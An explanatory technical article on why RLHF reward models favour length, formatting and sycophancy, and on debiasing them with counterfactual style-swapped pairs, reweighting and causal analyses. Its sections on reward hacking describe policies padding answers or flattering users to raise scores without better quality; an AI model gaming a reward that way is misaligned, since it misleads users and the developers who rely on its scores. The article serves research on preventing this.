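# Debiasing reward models during training with counterfactual data and causal objectives

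## What is a reward model, and when is it biased?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models late in the training of a language model, to improve its answers once it can write fluent text. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three phases. The developer fine-tunes a language model on good example answers, fits a reward model to human comparisons of responses, and then trains the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

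Many reward models score responses higher for length, formatting or agreement with the user, because these properties correlate with preferred responses in the training data. Debiasing during training means changing the data, the loss or the network to make the score depend less on such surface properties and just as much on whether the answer is good.

### From comparisons to scores

Human comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. Each choice yields a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels are noisy. The researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of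 the time, and the crowdworkers often chose responses containing web links that did not work.

The usual network, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, is a language model with a small linear layer on top. That layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single score. Training then needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

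$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual label:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that people prefer the chosen response is 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the predicted chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, and confident mistakes add the most to that average.

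Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score therefore means little on its own, and comparing scores across prompts is risky. Within a prompt, the differences can be quite trustworthy. Bai and colleagues found that their models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that people preferred responses as often as the models predicted, at least on data like the training data. However, the loss doesn't account for why a response won. If the chosen answer is both more accurate and longer, the network can lower the loss by crediting accuracy, length or some mixture.

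### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy, so a biased reward model can only choose badly among responses the policy would have written anyway.

Reinforcement learning updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting from the initial model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the expected score and reinforces responses that score above that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

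The exact solution to the penalised objective shows how a small bias grows. The ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes two equally good responses equally often, and the reward model gives one of them an extra 0.2 for its bullet points. With β at 0.1, the fully optimised policy writes the bulleted version $e^2$ (about seven) times as often as the other. The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as its direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

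Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. For a policy π and a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO uses this reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. Because a DPO model learns from the same pairs and loss as a reward model, it can pick up the same biases, and researchers have reported excess length in both kinds of model.

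Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward-model score while the quality of its responses stays the same or declines. A biased reward model encourages this. If it favors longer answers, for example, the policy can raise its score by padding, which is easier than improving the answer.

### Quality features and spurious features

A quality feature is a property that makes a response better for the prompt, such as correctness. A spurious feature predicts the labels in the training data without making the response better. Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features formally, relative to a fixed collection of responses and a fixed list of measurable features. A feature is spurious if, given the prompt and the values of all the other features, its value carries no further information about expected true quality. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the collection and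 the list. Length is hard to classify because a fuller answer is often a better one, and under this definition length can count as relevant wherever it tracks quality.

In practice, researchers mostly use one of two standards for bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) holds correctness fixed and requires that length alone not lead the reward model to rank a wrong answer above a right one, though the model need not be completely indifferent to length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement as the reference, so an unbiased model would favour a feature about as often as people do.

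These standards can disagree. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers as lists, the models they tested preferred the list 89.5% of the time. This looks like a severe formatting bias by one standard, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models among those tested departed from the human majority in only about 15% of cases. Whether to train this preference out of a reward model is a decision about what the model is for, which measurement alone can't settle.

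The biases that researchers report most often concern length, formatting (lists, headings, bold text), sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user), and tone. Reward models can score confident replies above honest admissions of doubt, and flattering replies above neutral ones. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections scored far above a reply that admitted not knowing. Several recent reward models penalize wordy answers, apparently because their developers overcorrected for an earlier bias toward long ones.

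### How researchers measure a bias

The simplest test for bias is to express a feature as a number and correlate it with the reward model's score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and quantifies paragraph bias by counting paragraph breaks. But longer answers may also be better answers, and a correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. In Fein and colleagues' results, the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, rose with length across a broad set of responses (a rank correlation of 0.27). On maths problems where only the wordiness of the correct answer varied, the same model fell into the group that penalises wordiness, so the correlation had the wrong sign as a measure of bias.

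Lamparth and colleagues use a more careful variant that fits the score to all the listed features at once, which separates the effect of length from that of, say, confidence. Even then, the result depends on both the model and the particular set of responses. A policy in training writes different responses, and the same reward model may be biased differently on them. Suppressing one bias can also push the policy towards another.

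A second kind of test measures how the score changes when the response is edited. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one property, such as jargon or vagueness. They then had it rewrite the result back to a plain version, so that both versions had passed through the rewriter and its quirks would largely cancel out. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ, as far as possible, only in the chosen property. The researchers scored pairs for 100 questions per property and collected three human judgements on each pair. A reward model's skew is how often it favours the exaggerated version, and its miscalibration is how often it contradicts the human majority. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five properties. This test comes much closer to a causal measurement than a correlation does, though its accuracy depends on the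 quality of the rewriting.

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on maths problems. For each problem, they took a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then compared how often the reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. A model without length bias should do so equally often for both versions.

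The remaining approach is to collect pairs in which the worse response has the style that reward models tend to favor, and count how often the reward model still picks the better one. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set drawn from a public collection of real users' votes, limited to cases where the voter preferred the shorter response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. RM-Bench, the benchmark that most debiasing work reports, includes pairs deliberately constructed to have this mismatch between style and quality.

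### RM-Bench and RewardBench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* from prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. For each prompt they obtained a correct and an incorrect response, usually from the same model, GPT-4o, so that the better response would not simply be the one in a stronger model's style. For chat they induced factual errors in good answers, and for code and maths they sampled until they had one right and one wrong solution. They then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. Comparing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

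| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response has the richer style in Easy pairs, the same style as the worse response in Normal pairs, and the plainer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that scored only style would get every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong, and would guess on Normal pairs, so its average accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance. A model that scored only content would do equally well on all three splits. Real models fall between these two, and they misrank a Hard pair whenever the bonus for style exceeds the score difference due to content.

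The top model in Liu and colleagues' 2024 ranking, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on similar data, a widely used public preference dataset, without any correction. Its scores fell in a similar way, from 87.6% to 70.6% to 42.4%.

The Hard score should be read alongside the Easy score. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues also tested, scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, which suggests a bias towards plain answers. A fix that raises the Hard score and lowers the Easy score by the same amount may only have replaced one bias with the opposite one.

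RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so it does not measure sycophancy or false confidence. It also does not fully separate style from content. In the chat area, the concise correct answer averages 40 tokens (word fragments) and the detailed wrong one 406, so the longer response may well contain more useful material alongside its error. Some of what the Hard split counts as bias could therefore be a defensible preference for fuller answers, though this is less plausible in maths and code, where the answer is simply right or wrong.

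Researchers also need to check whether a fix has damaged the reward model's general judgement, and they mostly use RewardBench to do so. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs a chosen response with a rejected one for each prompt, covering chat, reasoning and safety, and measures how often the chosen one gets the higher score. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), sets one correct response against three wrong ones for most prompts, so guessing yields 25% instead of 50%, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original. One of its six areas consists of ties, which are questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

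### Fixing the model during training or afterwards

Some methods correct bias without changing how the reward model is trained. A developer can subtract a length penalty from the score while training the policy, or edit the trained reward model's internal state each time it scores a response. Fein and colleagues took the second approach. They averaged the difference in internal state between wordy and concise correct answers, treated the result as a "length direction", and removed that component from the internal state before the model computed its score. The correction takes little compute, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

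The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other problem. In the trained network, the signals for agreement and correctness overlapped too much to remove the first and keep the second.

Fixes made during training act before the bias is established in the network. They include new preference pairs, new weights on existing pairs, losses that penalise sensitivity to style, a small auxiliary model that absorbs the bias, and constraints on the internal representation. Most require at least a new training run, and many require the developer to decide in advance which features are spurious.

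## Why does a reward model learn surface features, and why does more data not cure it?

In open preference datasets, the chosen response is the longer one somewhat more often than not. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in three datasets. The longer response won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, where people judged long answers to general questions, and 59.6% in a collection of Stack Exchange answers labeled by upvotes. In RLCD, nobody compared the responses. Instead, a language model wrote a better and a worse reply under different instructions, such as an instruction to be unhelpful for the worse one. The longer reply was the one labeled as better in 63.1% of those pairs.

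Singhal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each dataset, sampled eight responses to each prompt, and correlated the scores with the responses' lengths. They repeated the training on data they had balanced by discarding pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts.

| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
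|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

A mild imbalance turned into a strong correlation, but the size of the imbalance doesn't explain the correlation's strength, since WebGPT has the mildest imbalance and the highest correlation. The reward model also learned least from WebGPT, where its 61.5% accuracy is only six points better than always choosing the longer response. Perhaps length matters most where quality is hardest to detect. Singhal and colleagues found some support for this when they tracked the score gap on each training pair. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero. The model's confident predictions followed length, and in the great majority of its confident mistakes it favoured a longer response that the label had rejected.

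These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but the uncorrected reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 still did far worse on RM-Bench when style favored the worse response. Balancing the data lowered accuracy by seven to nine points, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation.

### Where the weight on length comes from

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough to solve by hand to work out why surface features are learned. Their theory is for DPO, but it covers a linear reward model as the special case where β is 1 and all weights start at zero.

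Suppose a fixed list of numbers φ describes each response, and the score is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ. Some of the numbers are quality features and the rest are spurious. For each preference pair, let Δφ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is then −log σ(βθ·Δφ), and a training step moves the weights in the direction

$$\big(1-\sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

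averaged over the pairs. At the start θ is zero, so the factor in front is ½ for every pair and the first step points along μ, the average of Δφ. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight immediately.

That alone doesn't settle where training ends up, because the factor shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. When the score gaps are small, the factor is close to ½ − βθ·Δφ/4. Substituting this and setting the average step to zero gives

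$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Here Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. It records how much each feature varies across pairs and how far the features vary together (measured around zero and not around the mean). With one quality feature, one length feature, variances of 1, a covariance of ρ, and β = 1, the formula reduces to

$$\theta_{\text{quality}} = \frac{2(\mu_{\text{quality}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{length}})}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{length}} = \frac{2(\mu_{\text{length}} - \rho\,\mu_{\text{quality}})}{1-\rho^2}$$

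Length can therefore acquire weight in two ways. One, which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias, occurs when chosen responses are longer on average, so $\mu_{\text{length}}$ isn't zero. The other is correlation leakage, where length and quality vary together and some of the weight that belongs on quality goes to length. Leakage happens even if chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones.

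With an average quality advantage of 0.04, an average length advantage of 0.03 and a covariance of 0.5, the weights are 0.067 for quality and 0.027 for length. The table shows how the weights change with the inputs.

| Case | Average advantage in quality | Average advantage in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| Smaller length advantage | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.080 | 0 |
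| Length balanced across pairs | 0.04 | 0 | 0.107 | −0.053 |
| Smaller length advantage, noisy reading of quality | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.023 |

With a length advantage of 0.02, the two routes cancel exactly and length gets no weight. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theorem, under which any mean bias or correlation makes the spurious weight "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero for only a vanishingly small share of possible values of μ and Σ.

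The exception is less unusual than it sounds. A length advantage of 0.02, which is 0.5 × 0.04, is exactly what appears when people choose on quality alone, following the Bradley-Terry model, and longer answers happen to be better. The training loss then describes the labels correctly, and enough data recovers the true weights, with zero on length. So a correlation between length and quality isn't enough to produce a lasting bias in this model, and the extra 0.01 in the starting example must have another source.

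One possible reason reward models favor length is that people like longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer more detail, so it is unclear whether length is really a spurious feature.

Another reason is that a reward model infers quality from text imperfectly. In the last row of the table, the labels still depend only on quality, but noise in the model's reading of quality doubles that reading's variance from 1 to 2. Length now gets a weight of 0.023, because it carries information about quality that the noisy reading has lost. More pairs don't change this unless they also help the network judge quality better. I think this is the most likely explanation for WebGPT, where the reward model learned little about quality and relied most on length.

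Stopping training too soon can also leave some weight on length. Even when the final weight on length is zero, slow gradient descent from zero first raises it to about 0.015 and then brings it back down, because the early steps depend on the averages and not on the correlation.

The balanced row shows why balancing lengths can overcorrect. If longer answers tend to be better but chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones, the best-fitting model penalises length. The small negative correlations that Singhal and colleagues found after balancing WebGPT and Stack Exchange have the sign this predicts. RLCD doesn't fit this pattern, and a two-feature model can't explain the exception.

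The theory rests on three assumptions:

- The score is a weighted sum of fixed features (for DPO, a log-linear policy). A real network learns its features during training.
- Score gaps are small. The approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for scaled gaps up to 1, and by up to 0.12 for gaps of 2. With larger gaps, Moya and colleagues had to rescale the predicted weights to match the fitted ones.
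- Human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features of a response change. This sits awkwardly with the theorem, since labels of this kind can produce the exact cancellation above. Some of Moya and colleagues' own simulations drop the assumption and let the labels depend on both sorts of feature.

### What more data can and can't fix

The formula for θ does not depend on the number of pairs. It gives the weights that training would reach with unlimited data, so more pairs from the same source only bring the model closer to those weights.

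Moya and colleagues use this to split a model's error under new conditions into two parts. The estimation error comes from fitting the weights to a finite sample, and in their bound it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The shift error is the gap between the weights that unlimited training data would give and the weights that would work best under the new conditions. Collecting more pairs from the original source does not change it.

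How much the shift error matters depends on how far the spurious feature's behaviour changes. To a first approximation, the change in the training objective is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_{\text{length}}\,\big(\mu_{\text{length}}^{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{length}}^{\text{train}}\big)$$

The weight on length does no harm as long as length predicts preference as well as it did before. But if the length advantage in the starting example flips from 0.03 to −0.03 while quality stays the same, the average score gap between better and worse responses falls by nearly half, from 0.0035 to 0.0019.

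Training a policy can cause such a shift by itself. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, PPO raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, while the responses in the preference data averaged 169. The reward model was then scoring answers that differed from its training data in length, the feature it had overweighted.

The result applies only to adding more data of the same kind. Pairs from a different source change μ and Σ, and therefore the weights. Moya and colleagues' remedy does this by adding pairs of equal quality that differ in style.

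### Does the mechanism survive in real networks?

Moya and colleagues tested this explanation in three settings. In a linear simulation, they trained on between 200 and 50,000 pairs, then reversed the direction of the spurious feature. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy rose slightly on familiar data but levelled off just below chance on the reversed data.

They then used a fixed random network to mix the quality and spurious features, and trained a small neural network to learn preferences from the result. The trained network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they opposed it. With the correlation reversed, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

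The language-model test used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 invented hotel comparisons. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Building age, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not affect the labels, but the better hotel in the training data almost always had more impressive values for these attributes. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer tracked quality, and 64% when they favored the worse hotel.

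The hotel labels don't depend on lobby size, so a preference for big lobbies can't explain the result. The model learned the irrelevant attributes because using them to predict the label was easier than working out each hotel's value. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about the size of its effect, because Moya and colleagues set the strength of the spurious correlation to 0.99, whereas length picks the winner in only 56 to 63% of real pairs. The test also used a very small model, and DPO instead of a separate reward model.

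### When the people who ask are the people who judge

Bias can come from the people judging the responses as well as from the responses themselves. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats preference data as an experiment in which the prompt and its two responses are the treatment and the label is the outcome. To learn what causes a preference, researchers would ideally assign treatments at random. Preference data often isn't randomized this way, because the same user writes the prompt and then judges the responses.

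Their example is a population of medical experts and lay users. Experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model without information about the user will learn that people prefer jargon on niche topics, and it will apply this to a lay user with the same question. Statisticians call the user's expertise a confounder, since it influences both the treatment (the text of the answer) and the outcome (whether the user likes it). The experts do prefer jargon, but the model learns their preference as if it were an effect of the text on any reader.

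Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on the dataset of Bai and colleagues, in which annotators judged replies to ordinary prompts for helpfulness and replies to provocative prompts for harmlessness. They used a version with added synthetic labels, so that every pair was judged on both objectives, and varied how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They told the models which objective applied. When the match was perfect, as in the original data, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of a reply to a provocative prompt. Accuracy on these cases rose as more of them appeared in training. More of the original data wouldn't have helped, because it contains no mismatched cases.

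Strong correlation between features makes a reward model generalize worse even without a confounder. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training pairs. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on test pairs similar to the training pairs and 59.7% on pairs where the correlation was negative. At 0.9, accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs fell to 57.8%. The two features have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, UltraFeedback, so the 0.6 case is realistic.

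Unlimited data would in principle cure this problem, because every combination of the two features occurs, even if some are rare. The problem therefore belongs with the estimation error that Moya and colleagues describe. In practice, a developer with a fixed budget may not be able to tell the two kinds of error apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that changes to the network's design helped with confounding, but they argue that such changes have inherent limits. They would prefer that developers deliberately vary the features of responses instead of gathering preferences passively.

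## How are style-swapped pairs made, and what do they change?

A developer can deliberately vary the features of responses by editing existing answers. Suppose a reward model scores answers higher for using jargon. The developer can have a language model add jargon to an answer that people rejected, then train the reward model to keep ranking the edited answer below the better one. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation, and they used it on text classifiers, including models of natural language inference, before applying it to reward models. This version requires the developer to identify the bias and describe it to the language model.

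### The pipeline

The first step is to choose a feature to change. Bharadwaj and colleagues picked five that are common in text by language models: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead trained a language model to describe what a reward model favours. They tested each description by adding the property to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. From 50 response pairs, they identified six suspect features, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details.

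Bharadwaj and colleagues start with the public dataset already used to train their reward models and look for pairs in which neither response shows the feature. GPT-4o then rewrites the rejected response to add it. For length, the instruction is "Adjust the original response to make it longer, but change *nothing* else."

The developer should then check the rewrite. He et al. use GPT-4o to confirm that the property is present and that the chosen response is still better. The pipeline Bharadwaj et al. describe has no check at this point.

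The label carries over from the original pair, so no person judges the new one. This saves money, but the label stays correct only if the rewrite hasn't made the rejected response better than the chosen one.

The last step is to fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues needed only 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs to keep the training data from drifting too far from normal conversations.

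### One pair and its effect on the loss

Suppose the question is "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", the chosen answer is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress", and the rejected answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." Both answers come from examples by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their jargon version of the rejected answer lists the same two benefits but uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The new training pair consists of the original chosen answer, still labelled chosen, and this jargon version.

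Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.0 and the plain rejected answer 0.4, and adds a bonus of 1.0 for jargon. The original pair has a score gap of 0.6 and a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.44. Neither answer contains jargon, so training on this pair doesn't change the bonus. The new pair adds jargon to the rejected answer, which raises its score to 1.4 and makes the gap −0.4. The loss rises to 0.91, and training can reduce it by cutting the bonus.

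| Bonus for jargon | Score gap in the new pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.18 |

The last row shows that the loss keeps falling after the bonus reaches zero, so these pairs train the model to penalise jargon, and only the rest of the training data limits that penalty. Adding a mirror-image pair, with jargon in the better answer and plain words in the worse one, would put the minimum of the combined loss at a bonus of exactly zero. Training on two versions of the same answer as a tie also aims for zero.

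### What 1,000 pairs can do

Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Average miscalibration (how often the model contradicts the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the model's skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
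|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Skew fell for every feature, as the label guarantees if the training works. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It may have worsened for lists and sycophancy, because the original models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from human judgement. A developer should therefore compare the model with people before making the pairs, because the method doesn't stop reducing a preference once the model matches people.

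RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same after each single-feature correction. The researchers also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 pairs for each. This reduced the models' preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

Two features of the test make these results look somewhat better than they are. GPT-4o wrote both the training rewrites and the test rewrites from the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure whether the models also resist jargon in text that people or other models wrote. For vagueness, where the gain was largest, the researchers themselves provided the human reference because the questions required specialist knowledge.

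The comparison is also only with the models before fine-tuning, and any extra training might help a little. He and colleagues checked for this by training a second copy of each reward model on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, a set of flattering, off-topic and otherwise score-gaming responses, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7% with counterfactual pairs and to 76.2% with ordinary ones, so roughly 70% of the gain came without any rewriting. On a second test, JudgeBiasBench, it rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with counterfactual pairs but only to 70.1% with ordinary data. The newest of their three models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, gained about a point on each test with counterfactual pairs, and more than half of that with ordinary data.

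### Varying length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, built pairs on a much larger scale and for length alone. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 rewrites of two kinds. Length-divergent rewrites keep the meaning but change the length, for instance by adding or deleting filler, repeating a point or summarising. Content-divergent rewrites keep the length roughly fixed but change the substance, for instance by dropping details or swapping facts.

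Kim and colleagues then used the length-divergent rewrites to find out which preferences depend on length. Suppose a reference reward model scores a long response A above a short response B. They shorten A to the length of B, giving A′. If the model scores B above A′, its preference has flipped. They count the original pair as length-biased when more than half of its rewrites cause a flip, and 47.4% of pairs met this test.

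Each flip becomes a training pair in which B is chosen and A′ is rejected. The same original pairs also supply training pairs in which A is chosen and A″, a rewrite of A with different content, is rejected, on the assumption that the rewrite made the content worse. The final set has 412,286 pairs. The loss is a margin loss, max(0, 0.5 − s_chosen + s_rejected), which stops pushing the scores apart once the chosen response leads by 0.5, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss never stops entirely.

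The new label for B and A′ is open to question. The dataset originally preferred the longer response, but the new pair trains the model to prefer the shorter one, based on a reward model's own score for a rewrite. If shortening A removed something useful, the reversal is reasonable because the content is worse, but the label is right only for the shortened version.

The table compares a 3-billion-parameter reward model before and after full fine-tuning on these pairs. The last row covers votes by real users who preferred a much shorter response over a longer one.

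| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 49.1% | 50% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 48.5% | 51.0% | 50% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% | 50% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Preferred response much shorter | 24.9% | 49.3% | 50% |

Kim and colleagues read this as less length bias with no loss of general quality, since the RewardBench average went from 48.6% to 50.6%. Length bias certainly fell. But a model that assigned scores at random would produce almost the same right-hand results, and the one area where the original model did well dropped by 23 points. RewardBench 2 doesn't settle the matter. The scores for its five non-tie areas average 29.3% before and 27.6% after, with guessing at 25%. (The paper prints 25.0% as the earlier average, which doesn't match its own area scores.)

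The policy results are better and hard to reconcile with this. Kim and colleagues trained a language model with PPO against each reward model and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. With the corrected reward model, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, or from 19.0% to 37.2% after a statistical adjustment for length, and answers became little more than half as long. Perhaps RewardBench is a poor test of a model this weak, or perhaps most of the benefit came from removing the pressure to write long answers. We can't tell which from the published numbers.

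### Using the edits only to set weights

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also makes edited responses, but uses them to measure how much each existing pair depends on surface cues. It then gives the more dependent pairs less influence on training, and doesn't train on the edited responses themselves.

Fixed rules edit the responses without a language model. The rules strip headings, bullets and bold text, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and delete repetition. They shorten the chosen response only where it is much longer than the rejected one. An edited response must have at least 55% of words in common with the original (85% for maths, 75% for code), and edits to maths and code must preserve every number. Pairs with no valid edit keep their full weight.

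For each pair, let m be the current score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and let $m_k$ be the gap after the k-th edit of the chosen response. The sensitivity score is

$$s = \text{average of } |m - m_k| \;+\; \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m_k < 0$$

and the pair's weight is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

The training loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the original pair, multiplied by w. Suppose m is 0.8 and two edits reduce it to 0.5 and −0.1. The average change is 0.6, and one of the two edits makes the rejected response score higher. With μ set to 0.2 for illustration, s is 0.7 and the pair gets 30% of its normal weight. If the edits had barely changed the gap, the pair would have kept almost all its weight, even if the chosen response was longer and had more formatting.

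The second term counts every edit after which the rejected response wins, including when that response was already winning before the edit. A hard pair that the model currently gets wrong can therefore lose weight even if style plays no part in the mistake.

The scores need continual updating because a model's dependence on style develops during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues use the ordinary loss for the first 5% of training, then recompute the weights as training continues. Calculating the weights only once, before training, gave 38.5% accuracy on RM-Bench Hard, below the uncorrected model's 41.3%. Continual updates gave 50.0%.

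That result is for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy barely changed on Easy pairs (91.3% to 91.1%) and rose on Normal pairs (74.4% to 78.2%), so the method did not simply replace a preference for rich style with one for plain style. Its RewardBench score rose from 83.2% to 85.5%. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less, rising from 49.8% to 54.4% on Hard and from 86.9% to 87.5% on RewardBench. Training throughput fell by about a tenth because the model also scores the edited responses. Hard scores are still far below Easy scores, so much of the style bias remains.

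### When the rewrite changes more than the feature

Every method above assumes that the edit doesn't change quality. But it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing its content, and language models often fail to do so. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the lengthened version of the sentence about exercise includes jogging and cycling, a target of 30 minutes a day, and a hormone linked to stress. Some readers would find this version more useful. Labeling it as the worse answer in a pair teaches the reward model to penalize detail as well as wordiness.

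A content-divergent rewrite can be more informative than the original. Kim and colleagues show several rewrites of a short answer about a singer's albums. One wrongly changes "fourth studio album" to "fifth", while another adds two hit singles and the albums they came from. The training rule treats both as worse than the original.

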